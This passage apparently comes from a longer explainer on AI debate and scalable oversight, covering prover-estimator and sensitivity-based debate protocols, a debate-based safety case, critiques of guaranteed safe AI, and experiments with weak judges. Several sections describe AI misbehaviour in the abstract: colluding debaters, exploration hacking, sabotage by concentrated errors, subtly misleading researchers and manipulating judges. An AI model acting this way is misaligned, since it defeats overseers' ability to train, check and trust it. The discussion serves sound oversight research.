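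The main theorem of the early version had an error that came from its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired it, and the corrected paper of July 2026 lists them as authors. The early definition used conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is wrong given the answers to others, while the new one uses marginal probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is wrong taken by itself. The difference matters for errors that tend to occur together. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug, and Bob says there is a 4% chance that 17 of the 66 are worthless, enough to overturn the majority, without saying which 17. Each of the 66 then has only about a 1% chance of being worthless, but if another one is, the chance rises to about 25%. The error Bob describes is therefore small in marginal terms but large in conditional terms. The early definition considered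 only small conditional errors, so it left out claims like this one, which a dishonest Bob could use. The corrected theorem requires more of Alice's arguments and so covers fewer of them.

Two problems remain. First, Bob has to weigh every combination of answers, and the bound on his work contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when $q$ is ten. Each step therefore has to split into only a few subclaims. Second, the proof shows only that a good Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the truth, which nobody knows, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him.

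### Objecting to a fragile argument

In 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the betting with a simpler procedure. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, says which are true, and combines them using a rule everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random and the debate continues on it. At the end, a person judges a single claim.

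One example is a dispute about whether most correct published papers support an assumption in a statistical analysis. Suppose there are 99 such papers and Alice says that 66 support the assumption. If most papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so she must be lying about at least 17. Without knowing which papers she is lying about, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a $17/66$ chance, just over one in four, of finding a lie.

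If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support her, a single lie could decide the vote. Each check Bob makes at random has a one in 50 chance of finding that lie, so he would have to check nearly all 50 to be confident of catching it. Instead, he objects that the claim is too sensitive and wins. Alice may have been right, but an argument that depends on one uncertain judgement out of 99 deserves little confidence when people can make mistakes.

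The general measure of this is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many queries a computation needs to make. Give each subclaim a weight $t_i \ge 0$ so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. For the 66 papers, a weight of $1/17$ each is enough, so $\rho = 66/17$, or about 3.9. For the 50 papers, each needs a weight of 1, so $\rho = 50$. Suppose Bob picks each subclaim with probability $t_i/\rho$. If errors have reversed the conclusion, the false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. Under the corrected stability condition, a step is $\rho$-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most $\rho$.

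Bob's chance of following the lie through all $d$ levels is at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and four levels, that is one in 256. An honest Alice who keeps to the limit never loses, so losing one run is enough to reject her claim, and about 1,200 runs are enough to catch a false claim 99% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each split, the full tree would have about 96 million leaves.

The saving depends on how the argument is built. In the earlier tree, each claim needed all three of its subclaims, so $\rho$ is 3. The protocol then saves nothing, because $3^4 = 81$ is the number of leaves. If all three subclaims hold and any two would be enough, $\rho$ is 1.5 and Bob catches a lie about one time in five. A mathematical proof is the worst case because every step is necessary. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could hand over formal proofs for mathematical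 subclaims and debate only the rest.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do much better. If every split in a tree has fractional block sensitivity of at least $\rho$, a checker that is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ has to consult human judgement at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ times. For $\rho = 4$, four levels and 99% reliability, that is at least 251 times. Changing some set of leaves would reverse the conclusion, but those leaves are so spread out that a checker who asks fewer questions will probably miss them. The bound holds even if the checker sees the entire tree and may question Alice at length.

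The count includes Bob's predictions of what people would say as well as the questions that reach a real person, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks very little but Bob has to go through everything. The bound also assumes that human judgement is a black box and that no two leaves ask the same question. Li and colleagues conclude that debate can go further only by relaxing the black-box assumption, but they doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement as one can read a program's code in an interactive proof.

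| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice provides | Every step of the argument | One level of subclaims at a time | One level of subclaims at a time |
| What Bob has to do | Read everything and find the wrong step | Give probabilities that Alice can't improve on | Calculate the weights and pick at random |
| What honesty achieves | Wins on each question | Pays best on average | Wins on each question, after enough runs |
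| Main price | The argument must be short enough to write | Unstable arguments fail, and training has to find a good Bob | Unstable arguments fail, and the number of runs grows as $\rho^d$ |

### Why the type of equilibrium matters in training

In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Under the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Bob follows the same procedure against every Alice, so he doesn't need to predict how she might cheat.

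Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. For every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who beats her, but different Alices may require different Bobs. Alice keeps changing during training, and if she learns a new trick before Bob has adapted to it, the training rewards her for using it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she trains against a Bob who is close to the best response to her current strategy.

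According to the paper, developers could also tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked, because she can't reach a known threshold without answering correctly most of the time. This check depends on Bob's skill, however, because Alice can also get a high payoff if Bob is weak.

### Unequal, colluding or reluctant debaters

Irving and colleagues assumed two debaters of equal and unlimited ability. Later protocols have weaker requirements. In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice. Under the sensitivity rule, Bob needs hardly any skill, but an honest Alice has to be able to answer every subclaim she raises, and every party has to accept the rule that combines them. If she knows the conclusion only from a learned hunch and can't turn it into subclaims she can answer, she loses even though she is right.

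Debate also relies on Bob wanting to win. The zero-sum scoring gives him no reason to help Alice, but a model may care about something other than its score. Two copies of one model would probably share that other aim and, like the genies in Christiano's story, might not need to communicate to act on it. If Bob sees a deliberate flaw in Alice's memo and says nothing, the judge sees the same debate as when there is no flaw, even if Alice has not obfuscated it.

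Where the combining rule in Li and colleagues' protocol is explicit, an ordinary program could do Bob's work, which consists of a calculation and a random draw. Li and colleagues do not discuss this, but it could remove much of the danger, because a program would not deliberately overlook Alice's mistakes. The result is close to the protocols with a single prover, and their paper shows that the robustness those protocols require is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. Bob cannot be replaced this way in doubly-efficient debate, because there he has to notice the mistake himself.

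Training should discourage collusion, since Bob wins if he speaks up and loses if he stays silent. But training can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes shows, so a model that never tries a strong counterargument is never rewarded for one. Buhl and colleagues call it exploration hacking when a model avoids high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Like withholding a proof, this is hard to tell from honest inability.

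Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, but they say nobody yet knows how to get them robustly. One of their early ideas is to take many attempts by a weaker but trusted model and require the stronger model to do at least as well as the best of them. Developers could also stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her score hardly falls, Bob probably has no strong replies left to discover. This helps only if the further training makes Bob try, because her score would also stay the same if Bob were deliberately holding back. Another idea is to train models to hold back on purpose and then test which methods expose them.

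### A safety case built on debate

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will do no unacceptable harm where its developers use it. The one Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2025 is useful because it shows how much debate needs besides a good protocol. It concerns the AI researcher in a sealed datacentre and has four premises.

The first premise is that training has taught the debaters to play the game well, that is, close to its best equilibrium. This requires that strong players exist that need only realistic computing power, which a theorem could establish. Training must also have converged, which developers can see when further training brings little improvement. Finally, the debaters must not have settled on a merely passable way of playing. The main threat to this last condition is that the debaters hold back, and the sketch leaves the evidence for it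 blank.

Next, a debater that plays well must answer correctly in all but a small share of cases. Nobody can compare the answers with the truth directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal process that expands every argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. Debate must give nearly the same answers as that process, and obfuscated arguments are the main known reason it might not. The process must also reach the truth. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument, and some falsehoods may survive because a debater uses a word in different senses on different branches. Cross-examination would catch such a change of meaning, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. The judges must not make systematic mistakes, and the model that stands in for them must predict their judgments accurately. If that model pursued aims of its own, it could collude with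 the AI in training, which would be as bad as collusion between the debaters.

Buhl and colleagues hoped that the prover-estimator protocol, then forthcoming, would deal with obfuscation. The theorem they were relying on needed a correction, which came in July 2026. The sensitivity rule now gives a second basis for the premise that debate can deal with obfuscation. It also helps with the first premise, because training can reach a dominant strategy more easily. Both protocols still work only for stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that most research questions have them.

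The third premise is that the AI stays as honest in use as it was in training. The sketch relies on continued training for this. Every action and answer remains open to debate, and developers regularly retrain the model on the results. Training therefore never ends, even for an AI that behaves well only to get through it.

The last premise is that the remaining errors can't cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues assume that the AI uses each error in the most harmful way possible, and argue that sabotaging a research paper would still take many bad actions. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. A run then contains one bad action on average, and if bad actions occur independently, about one run in nine million contains ten or more. The finished paper must also pass every one of several separate debates before anyone uses it.

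The independence matters because an AI that chooses when to make errors could concentrate them in a single run while keeping its long-term average low. The resets between runs, the isolation of each run and the retraining are meant to prevent this. Buhl and colleagues concede that copies of the same system might still coordinate without exchanging messages, and that an AI could deceive researchers over a long period with statements that are slightly misleading but never false.

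The last two premises fail for a system in which a single error would be catastrophic. The developers can't wait to collect errors and retrain, and a low error rate doesn't rule out a catastrophic error early on. Buhl and colleagues suggest running the debate on several candidate actions before the AI takes any, which would lower the chance of a bad one but not remove it.

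## Where does each scheme get the truth about human judgments and the world?

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched assumes that human judges make no systematic mistakes. Every scheme needs an assumption of this kind, because every check relies on something that is itself unchecked. A formal proof relies on its axioms and definitions and, if it concerns the physical world, on a model of that world. Debate and amplification rely on people's answers to small questions, and on any quotations, test results or data that the AIs can show them. Recursive reward modelling relies on the verdicts that people reach about finished work with help from earlier AIs.

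The theory of debate treats people's answers as the standard of correctness, not as fallible evidence. Li and colleagues, for instance, count a claim as correct if it agrees with the answers of a black box that represents human judgement. If everyone wrongly believes that a drug is harmless, a sound debate will conclude that it is harmless. The table shows what each scheme ultimately relies on for three kinds of question.

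| | Is every even number from 4 to a million the sum of two primes? | Will this dose harm the patient? | Is this contract safe to sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Axioms and definitions | A model of the patient's body | Somebody's formal reading of the clauses |
| Debate | One sum that the judge checks | The test result or study in dispute | A lawyer's view of the disputed clauses |
| Amplification | Many such sums | What the copies know or can look up | A lawyer's view of each part she asks about |
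| Recursive reward modelling | A person's verdict on the solution | A doctor's verdict on the advice | A lawyer's verdict on the review |

### A mathematical question

The schemes differ least on the question about primes. A kernel can accept a proof that gives two primes that sum to each of the 499,999 even numbers. In a debate, Bob names a number he doubts, such as 98, Alice answers 19 and 79, and the judge checks that both are prime and add up to 98. Amplification splits the range until each copy has one number. All three schemes reduce the question to arithmetic, which people agree on and a calculator can do for them.

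If the claim had no limit of a million, checking cases one by one could not prove it, and the kernel would need a general proof. Alice would win the debate if Bob couldn't name a counterexample, but the judge would learn only that Bob hadn't found one. Some questions also can't be settled from the axioms. If the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, so a kernel that uses them will never accept a proof either way. A debate about the hypothesis would still produce a winner.

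### Will this dose harm the patient?

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether 500 mg of a drug every 12 hours will harm a patient. A proof needs a model of how the body handles the drug. In a simple one, each dose of $D$ mg at once raises the concentration in the blood by $D/V$, where $V$ is the volume the drug spreads through, and the concentration then halves every $h$ hours. The peaks rise towards

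$$\frac{D}{V} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - 2^{-12/h}}.$$

Suppose that $V$ is 40 litres, $h$ is 6 hours, and trials found harm only above 20 mg per litre. An AI can then prove that the peaks stay below 16.7 mg per litre. But if the patient has weak kidneys that raise $h$ to 24 hours, the peaks approach 42.7 mg per litre. The proof is still valid, but its value of $h$ is for a patient with healthy kidneys.

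Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even with a perfect model of physics, we would need data to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. In one of their examples, an AI that diagnoses diseases, the specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations, and the world model covers the human body and the patient's environment. Somebody would still have to express both in mathematics.

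*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of that framework, defends it by arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact. A "sound over-approximation" allows a range for each uncertain quantity and supports only conclusions that hold across the whole range. For the drug, the model could allow any volume from 30 to 50 litres and any halving time up to 24 hours. The largest dose that is provably safe for all these patients is about 175 mg. That dose produces peaks of only 5.8 mg per litre in the patient with healthy kidneys, which may be too little to help.

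Human behaviour makes this harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If the patient might once take a double dose by mistake, the safe dose falls to about 135 mg. If the patient might take any number of tablets, no dose is safe. The set has to include what people really do but be narrow enough to leave a useful answer, and choosing it requires data.

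In a debate, Alice says that 500 mg is safe, and Bob shows the doctor a blood test that indicates weak kidneys. If nobody had done the test, the debaters could argue only about how common weak kidneys are in similar patients. In amplification, the doctor asks whether the patient's kidneys are healthy, and a copy may answer from the patient's records or from what is usual at that age. She can't tell which unless she asks to see the record. Every scheme is also vulnerable to gaps in the evidence. If the trials left out people with weak kidneys, the model, the debaters and the copies may all be wrong in the same way.

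A new measurement can correct them. The co-author's defence recommends monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a more cautious procedure if the results differ from the model's predictions. Here the doctor could test the patient's blood just before the second dose. The model predicts 3.1 mg per litre, while a patient with weak kidneys would have 8.8. The test would catch this before the second dose raised that patient's level to 21.3. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring tests the model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The objection does show that the term "guaranteed safe" overstates what this kind of proof establishes.

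### Contracts, memos and preferences

An AI could prove that a bank will never owe more than £2 million under a contract, once somebody has translated the clauses into a formal language. If a clause requires "reasonable notice", somebody also has to decide what is reasonable. The proof then assumes the answer to the hardest part of the question, for example that 30 days is reasonable notice.

In a debate, a lawyer can be asked that question, but her own opinion can't settle it, because a court will decide what the clause means. Her answer is a prediction about other people's judgement, and it may be wrong.

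The right recommendation in the bank's memo depends partly on the manager's considered preference. If she says she would rather lose £200,000 than risk paying salaries late, no measurement or court can show that she is mistaken, though she may be misinformed about the risk or answer differently tomorrow. A scheme that ends at human answers is best suited to this kind of question. For the drug, people's answers are useful only as far as they match what the drug does.

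### How much can people specify?

Miranda makes the broadest claim for formal methods, arguing that if most of what people care about can be expressed mathematically, many oversight problems reduce to asking the right question. Miranda says a rich enough formal language could express even love. This claim concerns the structure of what people mean by a relationship, and Miranda does not suggest that formal statements could replace one.

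Even if Miranda is right, being able to express something is only a small part of specifying it. The bank can easily write that a disruption is minor if fewer than 50 payments arrive late, but it is harder to know whether that is what the manager means by "minor". Miranda accepts that knowing what people want may be the part they can't hand over.

Tegmark and Omohundro hold that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems. They imagine AI that refuses to design any molecule that isn't provably safe for humans, and secure hardware whose highest-level rules might encode basic human values. They compare this to drug regulation, in which a company must prove to government experts that its drug meets safety standards. The company submits trial results, not a mathematical proof, and the experts judge whether the evidence is good enough. The comparison supports making developers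 responsible for showing that their systems are safe, but it doesn't show that they could do so by proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious. They call "harm" a vague predicate because people sometimes disagree about whether someone has been harmed. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, while a rule that it must never give advice it believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Developers could use a measurable stand-in for harm, but an AI that optimises against it may find cases where the stand-in doesn't match actual harm.

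"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every situation. At level 1, a pool of people judges safety by intuition. At level 4, a logical formula refers to a neural network that has learned to recognise a concept such as harm. A proof at level 4 shows that the AI avoids whatever the network labels as harm. If the network learned its labels from people, the proof depends on human judgments, as does a debate judged by a model that imitates a human. The proof rules out errors of logic but does not correct errors in the labels.

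Several critics argue that the limits are much tighter. "In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI" quotes Andrew Dickson, who argues that guarantees can at best cover simplified, uncertain representations of the world. His example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved that its software would run as designed, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He thinks proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

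Von Hippel supports formal oversight but lists its gaps in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*. Besides incomplete specifications and attacks on the verifier, he names dangers that nobody could specify, such as psychologically harmful information in the code. Many tasks have nothing to do with code, though he thinks formal methods may help with some of them, such as working with the French legal code. He also thinks nobody has come close to making specifications easy to write. A commenter replied that better tools would only move the problem elsewhere, and von Hippel agreed. Formalisation splits the question of whether something is true of the world into whether it follows from the specification, which a machine can check, and whether the specification captures the world, which no check inside the system can settle.

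### Guarantees with probabilities

Dickson's critique assumes that proponents want to prove failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can itself refer to the probability of harm, and Tegmark and Omohundro also call for proofs that keep the probability of bad outcomes below a stated limit. The co-author's defence distinguishes three kinds of proof. For the drug, they would look roughly like this:

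- The hospital's system never gives two interacting drugs within the same hour.
- The chance that the peak exceeds 20 mg per litre is at most 1%.
- A computer's estimate of that chance approaches a correct upper limit as it runs for longer.

The third kind is the weakest, because nobody may know how close the estimate is when the computer stops.

These proofs avoid the objection that certainty is impossible, but their probabilities must still come from outside the proof. If researchers study 3,000 patients and all fall within the model's ranges, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one patient in 1,000 falls outside them, provided that future patients resemble those studied. A proof can use this figure in a long calculation, but it can't make the figure more reliable.

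The defence also gives an example of a more modest specification. To show that a virus can't infect a human, it is enough to check each protein the virus produces against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in, without simulating a whole body. This test would reject some useful gene therapies, and the co-author concedes that it is beyond current capabilities. It also replaces "safe for humans" with "cannot enter human cells", and a virus that can't enter human cells could still cause a famine by destroying crops.

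Dalrymple and colleagues give another reason for optimism. If an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This gives little reason to think people could inspect such a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the model covers human behaviour. Also, a model accurate enough for one attack to succeed may not be accurate enough for a guarantee, which has to cover every possible attack.

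The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The co-author thinks the approach poorly suits chatbots and problems that depend on what particular people do, and recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and software security. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. For the bank's memo, such a model might have to allow that a clever enough text could persuade the manager of anything, and then no memo would pass, just as no dose was safe for a patient who might take any number of tablets.

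### An incompleteness result

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that a limit applies to every policy of a certain kind, however well people specify it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity.

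Suppose a theory could prove, for some text $x$, that "$x$ complies with the policy and has complexity above $n$". A program could then search the theory's proofs for a statement of this form and print its $x$. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number $n$, so its length is at most about $c + \log n$ for some constant $c$. For large $n$ this is less than $n$, so $x$ would have complexity below $n$ and the proved statement would be false. A theory that proves only true statements therefore can't prove any statement of this form once $n$ is large enough.

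This theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant output above a given complexity. It concerns proofs that an output is both compliant and complex, but people only need proof that it complies. For example, a sorted list of a million random numbers has high complexity, but a proof that it is in order only has to compare each number with the next. Whenever a finite calculation can settle compliance, every compliant output has a proof.

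Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each output, but if the conclusion were right, the outputs in question would have no proofs to attach. Some policies, such as "this program never stops", do have true cases that a given theory can't prove, as Gödel and Turing's work in the 1930s already implied.

### Mistakes that people share

Repetition and robust procedures can reduce random human mistakes. They don't help with a mistake that most people make.

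Suppose each person misjudges 20% of a set of questions. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 people is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. Now suppose one question in ten is misleading, perhaps because an unfamiliar drug has a familiar name. On those, 80% of people are wrong, and on the rest about 13% are. Each person is still wrong about 20% of the time overall. But a majority of 11 is now wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority of a thousand would do no better, because both fail on almost every misleading question.

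The stability condition doesn't solve this either. In Li and colleagues' example, Alice cites 66 of 99 papers, and Bob picks one at random for a person to judge. Suppose 40 of the 66 use a flawed statistical method that judges generally trust. Bob will probably pick one of those, and the judge will probably call it sound. Stability protects a conclusion against a few errors, wherever they fall, but this error affects most of the evidence.

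In a debate, unlike in a poll, Bob can tell the judge about the mistake. This works if she can recognise it once he has explained it. Someone who sees two equal lines as different lengths in an optical illusion will accept a ruler's measurement, even though the lines still look different. A judge who is prejudiced against a supplier may have no similar way to check her view, and the same prejudice may lead her to reject Bob's explanation.

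In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that AI safety needs social scientists, because whether debate leads to the truth depends on how people reason, and only experiments with people can establish that. They proposed having people play the AIs, so that researchers could begin before AI was good enough to debate. They wanted to know how well people judge by default, whether researchers can identify the good judges, and whether training improves the others. If the answers are favourable, developers could choose skilled judges, which would reduce common mistakes but not those that skilled judges also make.

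People can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Two managers may agree on every fact about the bank's sorting program and still differ on how much risk to accept. Li and colleagues' model has to give one fixed answer. In training, a pool of judges would teach the AI to satisfy whichever view is most common among them. Dalrymple and colleagues want the acceptable level of risk in a specification to come from collective deliberation. A written specification at least shows which view prevailed, so people who disagree can object to it.

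### Judges who can be persuaded

Tegmark and Omohundro prefer proof partly because they expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. In proof-gated acceptance, nobody has to read anything the AI wrote except, perhaps, a draft of the specification, so a manipulative AI would concentrate on that draft. In a debate, by contrast, the judge might read only what the AIs wrote.

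The theory of debate leaves out persuasion because it assumes that a judge's answer depends only on the question. A real judge who has read twenty skilful statements may answer the last question differently from someone who hasn't. If the theory counted the whole conversation as part of the question, the question would again determine the answer, but the correct answer would then depend on what the AIs had chosen to write.

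Bob provides some protection because he gains by exposing Alice's tricks. But he has no reason to object to an impression that helps neither side or that both want to create, such as the belief that debates are always reliable. The bank could also give the final question to someone who has not seen the debate. In the earlier example, a second employee could look at the two log entries and say whether they show the same failure. This works only if the question can be understood without the debate.

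### Does every question split into parts that people can judge?

Li and colleagues require any split of a question into parts to have a simple rule that gives the right answer to the question whenever the answers to the parts are right. People must also be able to verify that a proposed split fits this rule. The rule may reject a valid split that is too hard to verify, so some true claims will fail.

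A way of splitting a question can look good and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a supplier sends the bank a contract with 40 clauses, and the lawyer's rule is to sign if every clause is acceptable. Clause 4 lets the supplier change the fee schedule by giving notice. Clause 31 limits the supplier's liability to the fees in that schedule. Both are ordinary, but together they let the supplier reduce its liability to almost nothing, so the answers about all 40 clauses could be right and the decision to sign would still be wrong.

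The lawyer could add a question about each pair of clauses, but that would mean 780 more questions, and covering groups of three would take another 9,880. In a debate, Bob only has to point out clauses 4 and 31, if he notices them, while in amplification the lawyer has to think of the question herself. In both cases a person has to judge whether the split is complete, which may be harder than judging any of the parts.

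A formal specification has the same weakness, because its conditions can interact just as clauses do. Splitting a system into parts sometimes makes it harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can state formally what it means for an autonomous car to be safe even when they can't state what it means for its camera system to recognise objects correctly.

The bank's memo is difficult because its parts have no common unit, so the manager needs a rule for weighing £200,000 against the chance of late salaries. She could put a price on each late payment, perhaps £500, and calculate which option is better. Suppose the calculation favours switching, but she still wants to wait when she considers the whole case. She may have set the price too low, or she may be giving too much weight to one vivid memory of an angry payday. The debaters can argue for either explanation, but their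 only evidence would be another answer from the manager.

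## What have experiments with debate and task decomposition found?

To test whether people can oversee an AI that knows more than they do, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge cannot. They usually create this gap by hiding a document from the judge or using a weaker model as judge. They then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answers alone or after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. In most versions, that answer is wrong half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that researchers use consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback. A one-sided adviser can leave a judge worse off than no advice, so beating consultancy doesn't prove that debate is useful.

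### The first debates, 2018 to 2024

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time from six pixels revealed in a debate. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Players could reveal misleading pixels but couldn't change them, so the experiment tested how well debaters select evidence, not how well a judge weighs arguments. Barnes and Christiano ran physics debates with people, which revealed the obfuscated arguments problem but didn't produce an accuracy figure.

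Most later work used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories. In the usual arrangement, which Bowman (2023) describes in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the debaters read the whole story, and the judge sees only the parts of it that they quote. Reading a story takes a person 20 to 45 minutes. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of argument did not significantly improve people's answers. In 2023 Michael and colleagues hired members of New York University's debating team, who practised for months as debaters and judges. The judges' accuracy reached about 84%, about ten points higher than with a single consultant, and the debates were only 68% as long as the consultancies. But the judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

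*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is encouraging because training rewards persuasion. However, the honest debater had an advantage because the system confirmed that each quotation came from the story.

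Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges and added tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. Debate reliably beat a judge working alone only when the judge couldn't read the text that the debaters could.

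These results fit together if debate is good at passing on facts. One genuine quotation can settle a question for a judge who lacks only the story, but it can't give a judge the skill to follow a proof. Bowman also points out that in a long enough debate the debaters end up quoting the whole story, so the judge can read it and ignore them. A future AI may know things that people don't, but it may also reason in ways they can't follow, and tests with a hidden text provide little evidence about how well debate would work in that case.

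### Splitting tasks into parts

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in 2018 on five small algorithmic tasks, including the repeated rearrangement described earlier. A program with an exact rule for splitting each task stood in for the person. The model learned all five tasks without seeing correct answers to the full questions, and it learned only modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers. So the training loop can work when somebody has an exact rule for splitting the question, but the bank's manager has no such rule.

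Ought, a non-profit research group, tested people instead. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes its experiment with short arguments about film reviews, some for true claims and some for false ones. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the other steps. Their combined judgements exposed some of the false arguments, because at least one step looked implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and the method was already brittle for arguments of one to five steps. The earlier calculation, with 81 leaves and a 1% error rate, was therefore optimistic about decomposition.

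*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu et al., OpenAI, 2021) tested task decomposition on a useful task, summarising books. A version of GPT-3 summarised sections of a book, then summarised the summaries until one remained. People judged the small pieces of this work without having read the book, and other people who had read it rated the final summaries. About 5% of the final summaries scored 6 out of 7, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% scored at least 5. Many read like lists of events. A likely reason is that the model summarises chapter 3 without access to chapter 30, so it can't select the details that will matter there.

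### Debates in which the judge sees everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal returned to tasks with no hidden text, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judge, a weaker model, saw the problem, the answer and the arguments. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer with no critic. This made consultancy a fairer comparison for debate than in most earlier studies, because the proposer did not have to argue for a claim chosen by the researchers.

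They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy in percentage points. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in full debates for which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself |
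|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of summarising it. Both conditions held in the top three pairings and failed in the other two. With gpt-oss, the judge checked for itself in 67% to 82% of reviewed cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, so adding a critic can make a judge do less of its own checking. When debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers, which matters for training because approving a wrong answer rewards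 the mistake.

Five pairings are too few to establish the rule. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. Their later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics and describes the condition as a minimum level of judge ability. This may be the same rule restated, or a rival explanation that fits the same pairs.

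Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing every later speech left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairings. So this experiment tested whether one good objection helps, not whether a judge can follow a long argument down to a single leaf. Elasky and colleagues say the obfuscated arguments problem doesn't directly apply to their format, which means their results can't show whether debate overcomes it.

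### People judging contested claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and had them assess factual claims about it after either a debate or a consultancy with a single AI adviser. Accuracy was about ten percentage points higher overall with debate than with consultancy, and mainstream judges benefited most. When the single adviser argued against their initial view, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

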